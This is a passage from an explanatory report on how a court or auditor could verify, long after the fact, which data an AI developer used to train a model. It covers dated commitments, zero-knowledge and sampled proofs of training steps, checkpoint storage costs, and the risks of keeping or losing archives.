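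A stable root key also signs the start of every certificate, so someone who stole it could start a false one. In Liu and Sharma's design, trainers send their certificates to a public server during the run, which would give the court an outside copy dating from 2027. They also describe a version that replaces the obscure code with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which takes more computation.

### Making a new proof from old data

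A developer that kept its starting weights and dataset could make a new proof with newer cryptography. Suppose somebody breaks elliptic-curve cryptography in 2032 and the developer makes a hash-based proof in 2035. The new proof can show that a certain dataset produced the model, but not when the developer chose that dataset.

| The developer's commitment to its dataset | What the 2035 proof shows |
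|---|---|
| SHA-256 digest with a timestamp from 2027 | The dataset fixed in 2027 produced the model |
| Pedersen commitment with a timestamp from 2027, not renewed before 2032 | A dataset that the developer may have chosen in 2035 produced the model |
| None with a date | The same |

In the second case, the broken commitment fits any dataset, so the developer could search for a clean one that produces the released weights, for example by choosing convenient starting weights or building artificial batches that move the weights toward the released ones. If the proof also enforces the seed rule of Choi and colleagues, this search becomes much harder, and even an undated proof would have some value as evidence. Nobody has proved the search impossible, but a dated commitment removes the need to rely on its difficulty.

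The new proof must also reproduce the released weights exactly. Most proof systems replace a chip's rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which would produce a slightly different model. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs in which both the prover and the verifier may round. The verifier accepts a result within a small distance of the exact answer and almost always rejects one beyond a larger distance. Such proofs might one day connect one saved checkpoint to the next. So far the result is theoretical, and the precision it needs grows with the number of consecutive layers of arithmetic, which is very large for 1,000 training steps.

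The amount of computation required is another problem. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes two ways to get a compact certificate. One folds the proofs of all training steps into a single proof, but the developer still has to prove every step. The other proves only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses, and the computation it takes doesn't depend on the length of the training run. The developer could do this in 2037 with only the final weights, but the publisher couldn't tell from the score which data the developer used.

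### Proving randomly chosen steps

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes, as a compromise, that the developer prove only a random sample of training steps. Before training, the developer commits to the procedure, the starting weights and the dataset. During the run, its chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. The auditor's device separately hashes the traffic between servers, so the developer can't fabricate a run.

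The auditor also commits to a secret random seed before the run and reveals it only after the developer's digests are final. For each step the seed selects, the developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step and proves that the results match the published digests. The proof covers the chip's rounded arithmetic. To save computation, it checks 4,605 random entries of each large matrix, so errors in 1% of the entries go undetected with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

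The paper estimates that proving one full step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors and cost $14,000. For a $100 million run, a mixture of 10 full proofs and thousands of smaller ones would cost $326,000. The developer would also lose 2–10% of its training budget, mostly because it would have to fix the order of additions. In the team's test with a 7-billion-parameter model, fixing the order slowed training by 1.6–8.2%.

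Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If 1% of all steps are false, 1,000 random checks have a 0.004% chance of missing them all. The publisher's archive is harder to detect because its 10 billion tokens would fill only about 667 of the 2027 run's million batches, and 1,000 checks would miss all of those about half the time. A 99% chance of finding at least one would take about 7,000 checks. The auditor could use the cheapest kind, which compares a batch with the committed dataset. At the paper's upper estimate of $12 each, 7,000 checks would cost $84,000, far less than the $37 million for repeating 370 segments.

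The 2027 developer can't use this system because, according to the paper, a working prototype will take about 36 months. Nobody has proved backpropagation in a chip's own arithmetic, even for a language model with a million parameters. The paper calls this its riskiest milestone and lists 12 other open problems. The first version also excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, although many leading models depend on both.

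Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also explain what later checks would require. Their basic design keeps the weights from only the last 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes and costs about $50,000 a year. An auditor who wants to choose any step to check once the run is over needs either all the weights or checkpoints from which the developer can repeat the step exactly. If the developer can't produce a selected step, the auditor must reject the record, because picking another step would let the developer discard the incriminating ones.

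### How much storage would it take?

The trillion-parameter model's final weights take 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A checkpoint for exact replay also needs the optimizer's state. With the common Adam optimizer, this state is a four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte running averages, or 12 bytes per parameter.

| Material from the 2027 run | Size of one copy |
|---|---|
| Digests of 1,000 checkpoints | 32 kilobytes |
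| Final weights | 2 terabytes |
| Dataset of 15 trillion tokens, as text | 60 terabytes |
| 1,000 checkpoints, weights only | 2 petabytes |
| 1,000 checkpoints with optimizer state | 12 petabytes |
| Weights after each of a million steps | 2 exabytes |

Slow archive storage costs about a dollar per terabyte a month, so the 12 petabytes of checkpoints would cost $144,000 a year to store. Ten years would cost about 1.4% of a $100 million training budget. At the price that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for their 81 terabytes, the same 12 petabytes would cost $7.4 million a year, so the developer should move the checkpoints to slow storage after the run. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint reduces the archive to 1.2 petabytes but raises the cost of repeating one segment from $100,000 to $1 million.

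The developer also has to reread all 12 petabytes whenever it renews the timestamps with a new hash function. At a gigabyte per second per machine, this would take one machine 139 days and a hundred machines about a day and a half.

### The risks of keeping everything

The checkpoints from the last weeks of training are almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model. The dataset may contain patient records, and copies of other publishers' books could expose the developer to further lawsuits. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer give the verifier only digests at first, and later supply the data and weights on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

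Deleting personal data can also prevent replay. Suppose 1,000 patients' records are deleted from the medical assistant's dataset, and each record appeared once, in a random segment. The deletions would affect about 63% of the 1,000 segments, and the expert could no longer replay those segments exactly. European privacy law lets a company keep data that it needs for legal claims, but a developer can't easily justify keeping every record for decades in case of a lawsuit.

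A guilty developer has a stronger reason than an honest one to get rid of its archive, since a replay could prove its guilt. In the copyright case, the judge's odds against the developer were 4 to 1 before any attestation. If 80% of guilty developers but only 20% of honest ones would report that their checkpoints were lost, such a report raises the odds to 16 to 1. If most companies routinely delete checkpoints, so that 60% of honest developers would also report a loss, the odds rise only to 5.3 to 1. A rule requiring developers to keep checkpoints would therefore make a missing archive more incriminating, even if some developers broke the rule.

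Outside custodians could make such losses much rarer. The developer could encrypt the 12 petabytes, divide them among five organisations so that any three can rebuild the archive, and split the decryption key in the same way. The five parts would total 20 petabytes. If each organisation independently has a 10% chance of losing its part, the chance of losing the archive is about 0.9%. A thief would have to steal from three organisations, and the developer couldn't destroy the archive alone. But the developer would have to hand over the parts in 2027, before it knows whether the archive will help or harm it in court.
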